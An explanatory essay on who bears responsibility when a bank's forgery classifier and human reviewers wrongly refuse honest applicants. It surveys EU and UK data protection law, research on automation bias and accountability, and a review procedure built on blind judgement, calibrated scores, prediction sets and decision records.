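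State law sometimes offers another way to seek damages. In Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court let people falsely found to have committed fraud seek damages directly from the state for violating the state constitution. The agency had taken their tax refunds or wages before giving them a proper chance to respond. Later that year, the state agreed to pay $20 million.

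English law makes it easier to identify the defendant. The Police Act 1996 makes the chief constable liable for officers' unlawful conduct on duty, and the police have to justify the arrest. But an officer needs only reasonable grounds for suspicion, which is a lower standard than that for charging or convicting someone. If a face match and some further evidence meet that standard, the arrest is lawful and the police owe the arrested person nothing for it, even if that person is innocent.

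### What the affected person can demand

Someone a bank has refused may care more about learning why and getting the decision changed than about compensation. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), the CJEU considered the case of a woman who couldn't get a mobile phone contract for about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. It held that people in her position have a right to know which of their data the system used and how those data led to the result. Sending her the algorithm wouldn't have been enough, because most people couldn't understand it, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might have been.

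For a forgery classifier, such an explanation might be that a sharper photograph of the hologram would have brought the score below the threshold. This would help an honest applicant try again, but it could also help a forger. Under the judgment, a company that wants to withhold information to protect trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

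This right to an explanation, like the UK's safeguards, applies to solely automated decisions, so a bank's decision falls outside those rules if its human review is meaningful. The ICO presents this to employers as a choice between involving a person in every decision and providing the safeguards. That is reasonable if the review catches most mistakes. But a careful reviewer can still be wrong, and a person they wrongly refuse has a weaker right to know why than someone refused automatically.

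Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to fill part of this gap. It lets people ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a person made it. It applies only to listed high-risk systems, so it should help someone whom a lender refuses because of a credit score, probably from December 2027, but is unlikely to help someone whom a bank refuses because of a forgery score. From July 2027, the money-laundering regulation will let the bank's customer obtain an explanation of such a refusal and challenge it, except where a report of suspected crime is involved.

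Other data protection rights apply whether a person or the classifier made the decision. In the EU and the UK, a refused applicant can ask for a copy of their personal data, which would normally include the score and the reviewer's notes, though a bank may withhold some of it to protect a fraud investigation. They can also have inaccurate data corrected. The bank might reply that its file is accurate, since the classifier did produce 0.93 and the reviewer did think the passport was forged. A sensible correction would keep that record and add that the passport was genuine. If the bank had reported its suspicion to a shared fraud database, it would normally have to notify the database's operator of the correction. The database entry could matter more than the original refusal, because other banks may reject the applicant for the same reason.

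### One of the forty

One of the 40 honest people whom the invented bank refuses applies for an account in an EU country in December 2026, with a genuine but worn passport. The classifier gives the passport a score of 0.93 for "forged". A reviewer employed by the bank examines the photograph, mistakes the wear for tampering and refuses her. As a result, her employer can't pay her for several weeks, which costs her 1,000.

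The reviewer looked at the document and had the power to accept it, so the decision probably wasn't solely automated. Article 22 then gives her nothing. The supplier isn't in SCHUFA's position either, because the bank accepts more than half of the people whom the classifier flags. She can still try a claim against each of the parties:

| Party | Her best argument | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Examined the passport carelessly | Probably owed her no duty to prevent financial loss |
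| Bank | Relied on a misleading score, in breach of data protection law | She must show that the score caused the refusal |
| Supplier | Sold defective software | Product liability doesn't cover purely financial loss |

Her strongest claim is against the bank. If the reviewer's screen showed "93%" when the chance of forgery was about 12%, she can argue that the bank processed her data inaccurately and unfairly. The CJEU stressed in the SCHUFA case that an organisation must be able to show that it complies with the GDPR's principles, so the bank would have to defend its use of the number.

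Her claim could still fail on causation. Suppose an experiment showed that reviewers refused 15% of wrongly flagged applicants when they saw the corrected probability, instead of the usual 20%. The misleading number would then be responsible for about 10 of the 40 wrong refusals. Each of the 40 applicants could show only a 25% chance that the number caused their refusal, and civil courts generally ask whether the breach more likely than not caused the loss. If nothing else distinguished their cases, all 40 claims could fail, even though the bank's mistake had harmed about ten of the applicants. Evidence in her own file might prove causation, such as a note in which the reviewer gave the score as the reason for refusing her.

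If the bank had shown the corrected probability, trained its reviewers and tested them, she would have even less to rely on. The decision would still be wrong, but the GDPR requires reasonable steps to keep data accurate, not a correct result every time. A negligence claim would fail because the bank owed her no duty of care, and perhaps also because it hadn't been careless. If each of the 40 lost 1,000, honest applicants would lose 40,000 for every 10,000 applications and might recover none of it.

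Her position improves if the reviewer only glanced at the score and clicked "refuse". The decision would then be solely automated, and the bank would need one of Article 22's exceptions. It might argue that checking documents is necessary for the contract, but it would have to explain why software had to check them alone when a human review costs only 10. It would also owe her an explanation and a chance to contest the decision. Her rights therefore depend on what the reviewer did in a few minutes she didn't see, and the bank holds the evidence.

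She may still be able to get an account. EU law gives legal residents a right to a basic one, and a bank that refuses must normally state its reason and explain how to complain. The bank can reply that the law forbids it to open an account for someone whose identity it can't verify. Her best answer is new evidence, such as confirmation from the passport office, which would remove the bank's reason for refusing her but wouldn't oblige anyone to repay the 1,000.

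## Who should bear responsibility: the competing arguments

The applicant in that example loses 1,000 and probably can't recover it from anyone. Whether somebody ought to repay her is a moral question that depends partly on what went wrong.

### Four sources of error

The invented bank wrongly refuses about 40 honest people for every 10,000 applications. If reviewers refuse a fifth of the genuine documents in every part of the queue, about 23 of the 40 are people whose documents scored around 0.90, where only 8% are forged. A bank that priced a wrong refusal at 1,000 would have accepted those applications without review, though it would also have let in nine more forgers. Suppose the bank investigates the other 17 cases and can then sort all 40 by cause:

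| Source of the mistake | How the bank recognises it | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Badly chosen threshold | The bank would have accepted the application if it had counted the applicant's losses | 23 |
| Defective model | The classifier flags a kind of genuine passport that the developer barely tested | 5 |
| Careless review | Other reviewers with the same evidence and enough time clear the document | 6 |
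| None of these | Careful reviewers refuse the document too | 6 |

Whether the 23 belong in the table is a value judgement. A bank that put the harm of a wrong refusal at 50 would say its threshold was right and those people were unlucky. The causes also overlap, because a wrong refusal requires both a flag and a reviewer who upholds it. A more careful reviewer might have overturned the flag for some of the 23.

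The last six cases are the hardest, because the developer, the bank and the reviewer all did what anyone could reasonably ask of them. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of situation a responsibility gap. He argued that we hold people responsible only for what they can predict and control. Neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns from data can fully predict its behaviour, so the machine may do harm for which we can't fairly blame anyone.

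In 2021 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the problem into four gaps in responsibility. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision, no official who can account for it to the public, or nobody who takes enough responsibility beforehand for preventing harm. These gaps need different remedies. If the bank recorded the reasons for every refusal, it could explain the six cases, but there would still be nobody to blame for them.

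One reply to Matthias is that the bank can predict roughly how many honest people it will refuse, though not which ones. A company that runs a process knowing its rate of harm has accepted that harm, even if no single mistake is anyone's fault. This is a good reason to make the bank pay for the six cases but a weak reason to blame it for them. People who disagree about who is "responsible" may mean different things by the word, since one person can owe an explanation, another can deserve blame and a third can owe the money.

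### The case for the reviewer, and the crumple zone

Supporters of holding the reviewer responsible say that giving a named person authority to accept or refuse the score ensures that someone actually judges the case. They argue that reviewers who face no consequences for being wrong have little reason to look closely, so their signature becomes a formality. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* warns that decision aids can act as a "moral buffer" that weakens their users' sense of responsibility. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that automation bias interferes with an operator's duty to exercise judgement. If they are right, a reviewer who simply copies the score fails in that duty even when the score is correct.

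The public also seems to want people to answer for decisions made with AI. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, asked 978 people in China about a fictional welfare decision. Participants thought it more legitimate for people to account for the decision than for the AI system, and preferred that the account come from the officials who operated the system rather than its developers. This is a reason to have an official explain the decision, but it doesn't show that the official should be liable for mistakes.

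The main objection to holding the reviewer responsible is that they may have had little control over the result. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the whole system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which newspapers blamed mainly on human error. The operators did make it worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

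In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled Volvo's automatic braking. The local police chief nevertheless suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

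Elish doesn't claim that operators always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't have known about the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the story became public. Operators are probably more likely to be blamed when people look for a culprit straight away, and at the bank the reviewer's name is the first one they find in the file.

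Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that a doctor may absorb legal liability for an AI recommendation the doctor couldn't fully understand, much as a heat sink absorbs heat from a machine. They explain that in England a patient can sue the doctor for ordinary negligence and collect from the hospital, whereas a claim against the developer would require expensive proof of a defect. Even when the hospital pays, the claim depends on a finding that the doctor was at fault.

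Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) calls for a change in the law for the same reason. The organisation defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in the outcome. *Doctors, bots and the buck*, by the patent firm Marks & Clerk, quotes Medical Protection as saying that a doctor could face a negligence claim for rejecting good AI advice or for following bad advice.

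The objection is strongest where the reviewer had no control. The invented bank's reviewers didn't choose the threshold or train the classifier, so they could be fully to blame for at most the six careless refusals. Even those may result from workload, and a reviewer who skims a file because of a heavy quota is less to blame than one who skims it to leave early.

### Does accountability make reviewers more careful?

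The case for holding the reviewer responsible also depends on the assumption that people check software more carefully when they know they will have to answer for the result. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 2000 with a simulated flight task and found less automation bias among people held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students who identified targets with the help of software. Students whose software was right 60% of the time made more mistakes than those whose software was right 80% of the time, but holding students accountable eliminated the difference.

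With professional pilots, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that imposing accountability in a flight simulator had no significant effect on performance. Some pilots said they already felt accountable, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that people who felt this way checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, or careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. Airline pilots already have strong reasons to avoid mistakes, so an experimenter can do little to strengthen them.

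*Check the box!* (2023) tested the sort of notice a bank might give its reviewers. In this experiment at the University of Graz, 93 participants, mostly students, had to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated the applicants. In each set of ten, the dashboard overrated two unqualified people and underrated one qualified person. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' files.

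One group learned that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision, and that they had to verify the ratings and explain their choices afterwards. Another group learned that similar systems make errors and that they should check all the relevant information. A control group received only basic instructions. People in the responsibility group felt more responsible than the control group (3.5 against 2.6 on a five-point scale), but only the group that had learned about errors checked the files more than the control group did.

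Both groups were told to verify the ratings, so that instruction alone can't explain the difference. Giving people a reason to expect errors may have been more useful than reminding them of their duty. But with about 31 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of responsibility.

A general warning that an aid can be wrong isn't enough either. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored simulated flight instruments, half of them with an automated aid. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges were always right, but they still followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions. They also missed an average of 2.4 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.2. Overall, though, students with the aid scored higher, with about 89 correct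 responses out of 100 compared with 84.

*Check the box!* summarises earlier experiments that got better results by letting people experience the system's errors during training. Sharing the task didn't help, because crews of two were as prone to automation bias as individuals.

These results suggest that adding a name to each decision would probably do little by itself at the bank, because its reviewers already sign their decisions. Most of the positive evidence comes from students doing artificial tasks, who had no responsibility until an experimenter assigned it to them.

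### Deferring for self-protection

Accountability can also make people worse at their jobs. Hall (2015), a review of research on accountability at work, notes that accountability has both weakened and strengthened biases. It cites a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who found that people tend to think more carefully when they don't know what their audience wants to hear, but often just conform when they do.

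The bank's reviewers can easily work out what their employer wants to hear, because accepted forgeries come to light more often than wrong refusals. Suppose a reviewer gets one black mark for every mistake that anyone discovers, and that the bank discovers 80% of accepted forgeries but only 5% of wrong refusals. By the earlier threshold formula, a reviewer who wants to minimise black marks should refuse an applicant whenever the chance of forgery is above

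$$\frac{0.05}{0.80 + 0.05} \approx 5.9\%$$

A bank that cares about honest applicants might want reviewers to refuse a document only when the probability of forgery is above 33%. A self-protective reviewer would refuse all 123 people whose documents scored around 0.90, unless something in the document was reassuring. If the bank instead judged reviewers on test documents, it would discover both kinds of mistake. It could then give two penalty points for each accepted forgery and one for each wrong refusal, which would bring the reviewer's own threshold to 33%.

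None of the experiments above tested whether the fear of blame makes reviewers follow a score. But research on mock jurors suggests that the fear would be reasonable. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues (2025) gave more than 1,300 American adults an imaginary malpractice case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by a radiology software company, gives the share who found the radiologist liable:

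| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |

In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

This may be fair, because a radiologist who dismissed a correct warning had more reason to look again than one who received no warning. The strength of that reason depends on how often the software's warnings are right. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rates. When they learned that half of its flags were wrong, the share who found the radiologist liable in the brain bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. At the invented bank,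 68% of flags are wrong, so a reviewer who cleared one by mistake should have a strong defence if the people judging the case know that figure.

Mock jurors were also more lenient when a radiologist had taken more care. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a 2026 follow-up in which nearly 300 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty if the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% if the radiologist had reviewed it twice, although the patient suffered the same harm in both cases. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Bernstein as saying that perceptions of AI and human liability are changing quickly. AJMC (2026) cautions that the study can't predict real verdicts, and that reviewing a scan twice might not help if the AI had also missed the abnormality.

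These jurors judged only missed diagnoses, not cases where a patient had unnecessary surgery because a radiologist followed a false alarm. The results therefore show why a reviewer might fear clearing a flag, but not how much blame they would face for wrongly upholding one. Lawton and colleagues expect many clinicians who can't accept the risk to avoid it by turning the software off.

### The case for the bank and the developer

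The bank sets the threshold, the workload and the training, and it keeps the savings. Compared with reviewing every application, the classifier saves it 9,707 reviews at 10 each, or about 97,000. The bank could compensate all 40 wrongly refused applicants for 40,000 and still save about 57,000.

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and judge, argued for assigning responsibility without relying on fault. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he proposed placing the cost of an accident on the cheapest cost avoider, the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost, which gives that party a reason to prevent the next one. In the earlier negligence example, the bank is the obvious candidate, because asking the issuing authority before refusing someone would have cost it far less than the loss it would prevent. Asking would also catch the six cases in which careful reviewers were misled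 because they saw only the evidence the bank chose to collect.

The applicant may sometimes be able to prevent the error at a lower cost, since sending a second document might cost her almost nothing. But she can do that only if the bank tells her it doubts her passport.

If the bank had to pay for wrong refusals, however, it would refuse fewer honest people but accept more forgers, as in the earlier comparison of prices. Unless those forgers' victims could also claim from the bank, this would shift some of the harm from refused applicants to victims of fraud. The British refund rules for scams create the opposite pressure.

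The bank can also object that it can't inspect the classifier, and that only the developer knows which passports were in the training data, what changed in the last update and where the error rates are high. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists users, technical design and organisations as influences on automation bias, so a developer may also share responsibility for how reviewers respond to the score.

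A developer's repair can help every customer at once. Suppose fixing the fault behind the five wrong refusals would cost 50,000. The repair might not seem worthwhile for one bank that loses 5,000 per 10,000 applications. If 100 banks of the same size use the classifier, their combined losses are 500,000, and the developer is clearly the cheapest cost avoider.

The developer's best reply is that it doesn't run the bank, so it doesn't know what share of applicants submit forgeries or how many cases each reviewer gets, and it didn't decide how much weight to give a wrong refusal. If it had to pay for every mistake, it would have to charge careful banks more to cover the mistakes of careless ones. This is a good reply to claims about the 23 threshold cases, but not to claims about the five faulty flags, unless the developer had warned the bank about those passports.

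Dividing the cost by source therefore seems fairer than choosing one party, but the applicant can't know which of the four rows she belongs to. A practical answer is for the bank to pay her first and then recover the developer's share, if its contract with the developer allows it. *Accidental injustice* (Fotheringham and Smith, 2024) argues that legal responsibility for AI in healthcare should be planned before the AI is adopted. A bank has the most power to negotiate before it signs the contract.

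### A fund for errors that are nobody's fault

According to Lawton and colleagues, Helen Smith and Kit Fotheringham have also proposed that clinicians and software developers pool their risk through insurance. A similar fund could pay refused applicants without anyone having to decide who made the mistake. At 1,000 per case, covering the six unavoidable cases in every 10,000 applications would cost 0.60 per application. Covering all 40 would cost 4 per application, before administrative costs.

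The usual objection to a fund is that it weakens the incentive to prevent mistakes, because a careless bank pays the same as a careful one. Insurers normally address this by charging more to customers with more claims, but that could backfire here. Most wrong refusals come to light only through appeals, so a bank that made appeals difficult would have few claims and pay a low premium. The insurer would instead need to base premiums on error rates from test documents or independent checks.

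A compensation fund is probably more useful for rare, severe harms than for account refusals. A bank can budget for six losses of 1,000. A small police force might struggle to compensate someone who spent months in jail because of a false face match, and an innocent person's compensation shouldn't depend on the size of the force. Even if the fund paid, the force would still have to find out what went wrong.

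### Whether human oversight excuses a bad system

These arguments assume that an organisation should be using the classifier at all. In a 2022 article on government algorithms, Ben Green argued that rules requiring human oversight can make that too easy to assume. He wrote that people often can't provide the oversight the rules require, but that their presence reassures the public, makes a flawed system look legitimate, and moves responsibility from the agency and the developer to front-line staff. The Home Office's defence of the low police threshold fits this description, since it relied on checks by officers whose accuracy the laboratory hadn't tested.

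Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt the system. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* similarly asks organisations to test whether users can still detect the model's failures after long exposure, and whether the workload allows proper scrutiny.

Green's argument is weaker where reviewers demonstrably help. The invented bank's reviewers clear 158 of the 198 genuine documents that the classifier wrongly flags. If the bank removed them because they still refuse 40 honest people, and then refused everyone with a flag, it would refuse all 198. Green could reply that the bank should first have to show that its reviewers are that good, and that a system that needs so much correction perhaps should not be used.

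In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price agree that simply adding a person is often poor regulation. But they point out that the person may be there for reasons other than correcting errors, such as explaining the decision, treating the applicant with dignity, slowing the process down or taking the blame. They argue that lawmakers should say which role they intend and give the person what that role requires.

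At the invented bank, a reviewer who must correct wrong flags needs time, corrected probabilities and evidence that the classifier didn't have. A reviewer who must treat applicants with dignity has to speak to them, which the bank's reviewers never do. A reviewer who must explain refusals needs to know why the classifier flagged the document. These roles can conflict, since twenty minutes on the phone with one applicant leaves less time for other files.

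Specifying the reviewer's role would make it harder for the bank to blame a reviewer for failing at a task it never equipped them to do, but it wouldn't settle who should compensate the six people whom careful reviewers refused.

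## Procedures that make reviewed decisions repeatable and defensible

The bank may have to show an auditor, a court or the applicant how it reached a decision, regardless of who pays for a wrong refusal. This is much easier if every reviewer follows the same procedure and leaves a record that others can check.

### Repeatable, correct and defensible

A decision is repeatable if the same evidence leads to the same decision each time, correct if it matches the truth, and defensible if its reasons and method withstand challenge. A decision can have one of these qualities without the others. If the bank automatically refused everyone whose document scored around 0.90, its decisions would be repeatable but wrong for 113 of those 123 people. A reviewer who refuses a forger because of his surname makes a correct decision, but not a defensible one. Careful reviewers still refuse six honest people,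 and those decisions are defensible but wrong.

A group of experts can repeat an error too. After the Madrid train bombings, FBI fingerprint examiners said they were 100% certain that a print linked to the attack belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, but it was not his. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) explains that a database search had suggested Mayfield, and that the colleagues who verified the match already knew the first examiner's conclusion. Their agreement was therefore weak evidence that the match was right.

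Experts can also disagree with their own earlier decisions. In a study that Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite, fingerprint experts who examined the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time. If the bank's reviewers were equally inconsistent, about 29 of the 293 flagged applicants would get a different decision if they were reviewed again.

A review procedure for the bank could have eight steps:

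1. Check that the photograph is good enough to judge.
2. Record the reviewer's own judgement before showing the score.
3. Show the score with its measured error rate.
4. Get evidence that doesn't derive from the score.
5. Apply written criteria.
6. Send disagreements to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first result.
7. Sign the decision.
8. Offer an appeal.

The bank should check the photograph before the classifier runs. If reviewers ask for a better picture only after seeing a high score, they treat suspected applicants differently from everyone else. Software can probably check simple requirements, such as four visible corners and no glare on the hologram, within seconds. The main drawback is that some honest applicants will give up when the bank asks for another photograph.

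### Judging before seeing the score

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people online to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a pictured meal and replace it. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing, because they are meant to make people think before they accept advice.

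| What participants saw | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Suggestion with cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people's accuracy more than tripled if they were forced to think, but they still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing people to think also made them slightly less likely to accept good advice. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so deciding before seeing the AI's advice may be no better than a short wait.

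The bank could benefit more than these participants did, because 68% of its flags are wrong, compared with 25% of the AI's suggestions. If people's accuracy on right and wrong suggestions stayed the same, overall accuracy at a 68% error rate would be about 28% with immediate suggestions, 40% with forcing and 46% with no AI. These figures are rough, because people might learn to distrust suggestions that are so often wrong, but they are a good reason not to show reviewers only the verdict "forged".

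Judging a case before seeing the AI's assessment protects reviewers less from its errors if they can then change their minds. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases with witness statements and asked whether the probability of guilt was high, medium or low. In the last case, a fictitious AI contradicted the statements. 66% of the participants who judged this case before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards. But when the first group then had to confirm or change the AI's assessment, 43% gave the right answer, which wasn't significantly better than the 34% in the group that had seen the AI's assessment first.

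Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first eventually agreed with the AI, while 32 chose "medium". The wrong output seems to have made people unsure more often than it persuaded them. In a second experiment with 260 participants and clearer cases, people who hadn't yet seen the wrong assessment still judged more accurately. When the statements pointed to innocence, these people rated the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 among those who had seen the assessment.

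The bank should therefore save the reviewer's judgements from both before and after they see the score. If the reviewer changes their mind after seeing it, the bank should treat that as a disagreement and have a second reviewer settle it. Officials in Catalonia who use RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, see its rating first and then confirm or modify it. Agudo and colleagues report that the officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the people it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The 3.2% covers all ratings, many of which may be right, but without a record of what the officials thought before seeing the rating, nobody can tell how often they deferred to the tool.

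Hiding the score from the bank's reviewers won't fully conceal the classifier's verdict, because they know every document in the queue was flagged. The bank could mix in an equal number of documents from customers it has already accepted, so that no one would lose an account if a reviewer made a mistake about them. At 10 per review, the 293 extra documents would cost 2,930. They would also reduce the share of forgeries in the queue from 32% to 16%, and people tend to miss more forgeries when they are rarer.

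### The order of the evidence

Forensic scientists have a more general method for deciding what an examiner should see and when. *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) starts from research showing that people can reach different decisions when they get the same information in a different order. Examiners begin with the evidence itself. In an example from *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a handwriting expert studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. They then see other relevant information, starting with whatever is most objective, most relevant and least likely to push them towards one answer. Examiners shouldn't see irrelevant information at all.

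At the bank, a reviewer would look at the passport photograph first, then the data from the passport's chip, and only then the score. A second reviewer wouldn't see the first reviewer's opinion, and neither would see the applicant's address unless it was relevant to the document.

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested two kinds of information that such a method would hide or delay. They showed 149 Americans a picture of a criminal and three possible matches, all presumably innocent. When they described one randomly chosen candidate as having committed similar crimes, 51% of the people who picked someone picked that candidate, compared with the third expected by chance. In another search, they randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought candidates with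 higher scores looked more like the criminal, but they picked all three about equally often.

Irrelevant background may therefore do more harm than a score. The comparison is imperfect, though, because one search used Black faces and the other White faces, and most participants were White.

Evidence is mixed on whether the order of information protects people from bias. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, asked 308 laypeople to assess an offender's risk. Irrelevant information biased their assessments, even when the case information was presented in order of relevance. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, they say they tested only this one element, but still call the full method promising. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on examining evidence in sequence after the Mayfield case,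 but adopting a method doesn't show that it works. For now, removing irrelevant information seems safer than delaying it, and takes little effort once someone has redesigned the reviewer's screen.

When the screen shows the score, it should also explain what the score means. For a raw score of 0.93, it could read "about 12 in 100 documents with this score are forged". The main work for the bank is measuring calibration on its own cases.

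### Prediction sets

Software can also give the reviewer a prediction set, a shortlist of possible answers that contains the right one in a guaranteed share of cases. In the strictest version, the reviewer may choose only from the list. This suits questions with many possible answers. For example, a reviewer may have to identify which of 12 versions of a country's passport a photograph shows before checking the security features.

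The usual way to build the list is conformal prediction. The developer takes $n$ labelled documents that the classifier didn't train on. For each, the developer subtracts from 1 the probability that the classifier gave to the right version, so a large result means that the classifier did badly. For a guarantee of $1-\alpha$, the developer sorts the results and uses the $k$-th smallest as a cut-off $q$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up. The list for a new document $x$ is then

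$$C(x) = \{\, y : 1 - \hat{p}(y \mid x) \le q \,\}$$

where $\hat{p}(y \mid x)$ is the probability the classifier gives to version $y$. With 99 labelled documents and a guarantee of 95%, $k$ is 95. If the new document comes from the same source as the other 99, its own result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of falling at or below the cut-off, in which case the right version is on the list:

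$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The classifier's scores don't have to be calibrated for this to hold. A poor classifier simply produces longer lists.

The guarantee covers only whether the list contains the right version, and a reviewer who must choose from the list can still pick the wrong one. Suppose a reviewer identifies 70% of passports correctly unaided, and 95% of lists contain the right version. To do better with the lists, the reviewer needs to choose correctly from more than 74% of the lists that contain the right version (0.70/0.95). Choosing correctly from 85% of them would raise the reviewer's overall accuracy to 81%.

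The guarantee fails if new documents differ from the labelled ones, as they will when a country issues a new passport or forgers change their methods. Even when it holds, it is only an average over all documents. If the bank used prediction sets to classify documents as forged or genuine, a set that always contained only "genuine" would include the right answer for 99% of applicants but never help to catch a forger. The developer can fix this by calibrating forged and genuine documents separately, but needs at least 19 confirmed forgeries to set a usable 95% cut-off for forged documents.

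With only two possible answers, there is also little for the reviewer to do. A list with both answers doesn't narrow the choice. If the list has only one, the reviewer has no choice, and a regulator could reasonably call the decision automated. Letting reviewers answer "none of these" would give them back control, but they could then also overrule a correct list.

### Outside evidence and the second reviewer

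Asking the issuing authorities about all 125 people whom reviewers propose to refuse would cost 1,875, at 15 per enquiry. The authority should confirm the photograph as well as the name and number, because a forger can copy the details of a real passport. Some authorities won't answer, and honest applicants will have to wait for those that do.

Written criteria specify what the reviewer may conclude from the evidence. For example, a bank that checks passports might rule that visible wear is never enough for a refusal unless the chip or the issuing authority contradicts the document. Criteria take little effort to apply and should make reviewers more consistent, but a bad criterion leads them all to make the same mistake. If the bank's rules treated lifted laminate as proof of tampering, every reviewer would refuse the same honest people with worn passports. The bank should therefore test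 its criteria on worn documents that it knows are genuine.

A second reviewer should work without knowing the first reviewer's decision. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite several experiments in which verifiers who knew a colleague's opinion tended to agree with it. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes earlier research in which fingerprint examiners often abandoned their own previous match after learning that others had wrongly matched the prints.

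Which cases go to the second reviewer matters as much as blinding. The classifier has flagged every document in the bank's queue as forged, so reviewers overrule it only when they clear someone. If the bank sent only the 168 cleared cases to a second reviewer with the usual error rates and the final say, it would catch eight or nine more forgers, but the number of honest people refused would rise from 40 to about 71. To protect applicants, the bank has to send proposed refusals for second review too, at least when the issuing authority can't settle the matter.

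Two reviewers can also make responsibility less clear. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for human oversight, with a template for documenting who monitors a system, when they may intervene and why they decided as they did. It applies the template to a hiring system and identifies a risk that responsibility would be diffused between the system's two official overseers. At the bank, each reviewer should sign for their own judgement, and a named person should sign the final decision.

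The appeal should go to someone who took no part in the refusal. That person should look at the original evidence and anything new from the applicant before reading the reasons for the refusal. Each appeal might cost the bank 30 in staff time.

### A decision record

The woman with the worn passport, whom the bank refused in the earlier example, might have fared better under this procedure. Her record could look like this:

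| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Passport photograph; file hash begins 7f3a91c2; quality check passed |
| Classifier | Version 4.2; threshold 0.80 |
| Score | 0.93, shown as "about 12 in 100 are forged" |
| Reviewer and time spent | R17; 8 minutes |
| Judgement before the score | Refuse: laminate lifted beside the portrait |
| Judgement after the score | Refuse |
| Independent evidence | Issuing authority confirms number, name and photograph |
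| Reason | Written criteria don't allow refusal for wear when the authority confirms the document |
| Outcome | Accepted; signed by R17 |

The hash is a string of characters that a standard formula computes from the file. Changing a single pixel changes the string, so an auditor can check that the stored photograph is the one the classifier scored. This works only if staff can't alter the stored hash. A matching hash doesn't show that the passport is genuine, since an unaltered photograph of a forgery would match too.

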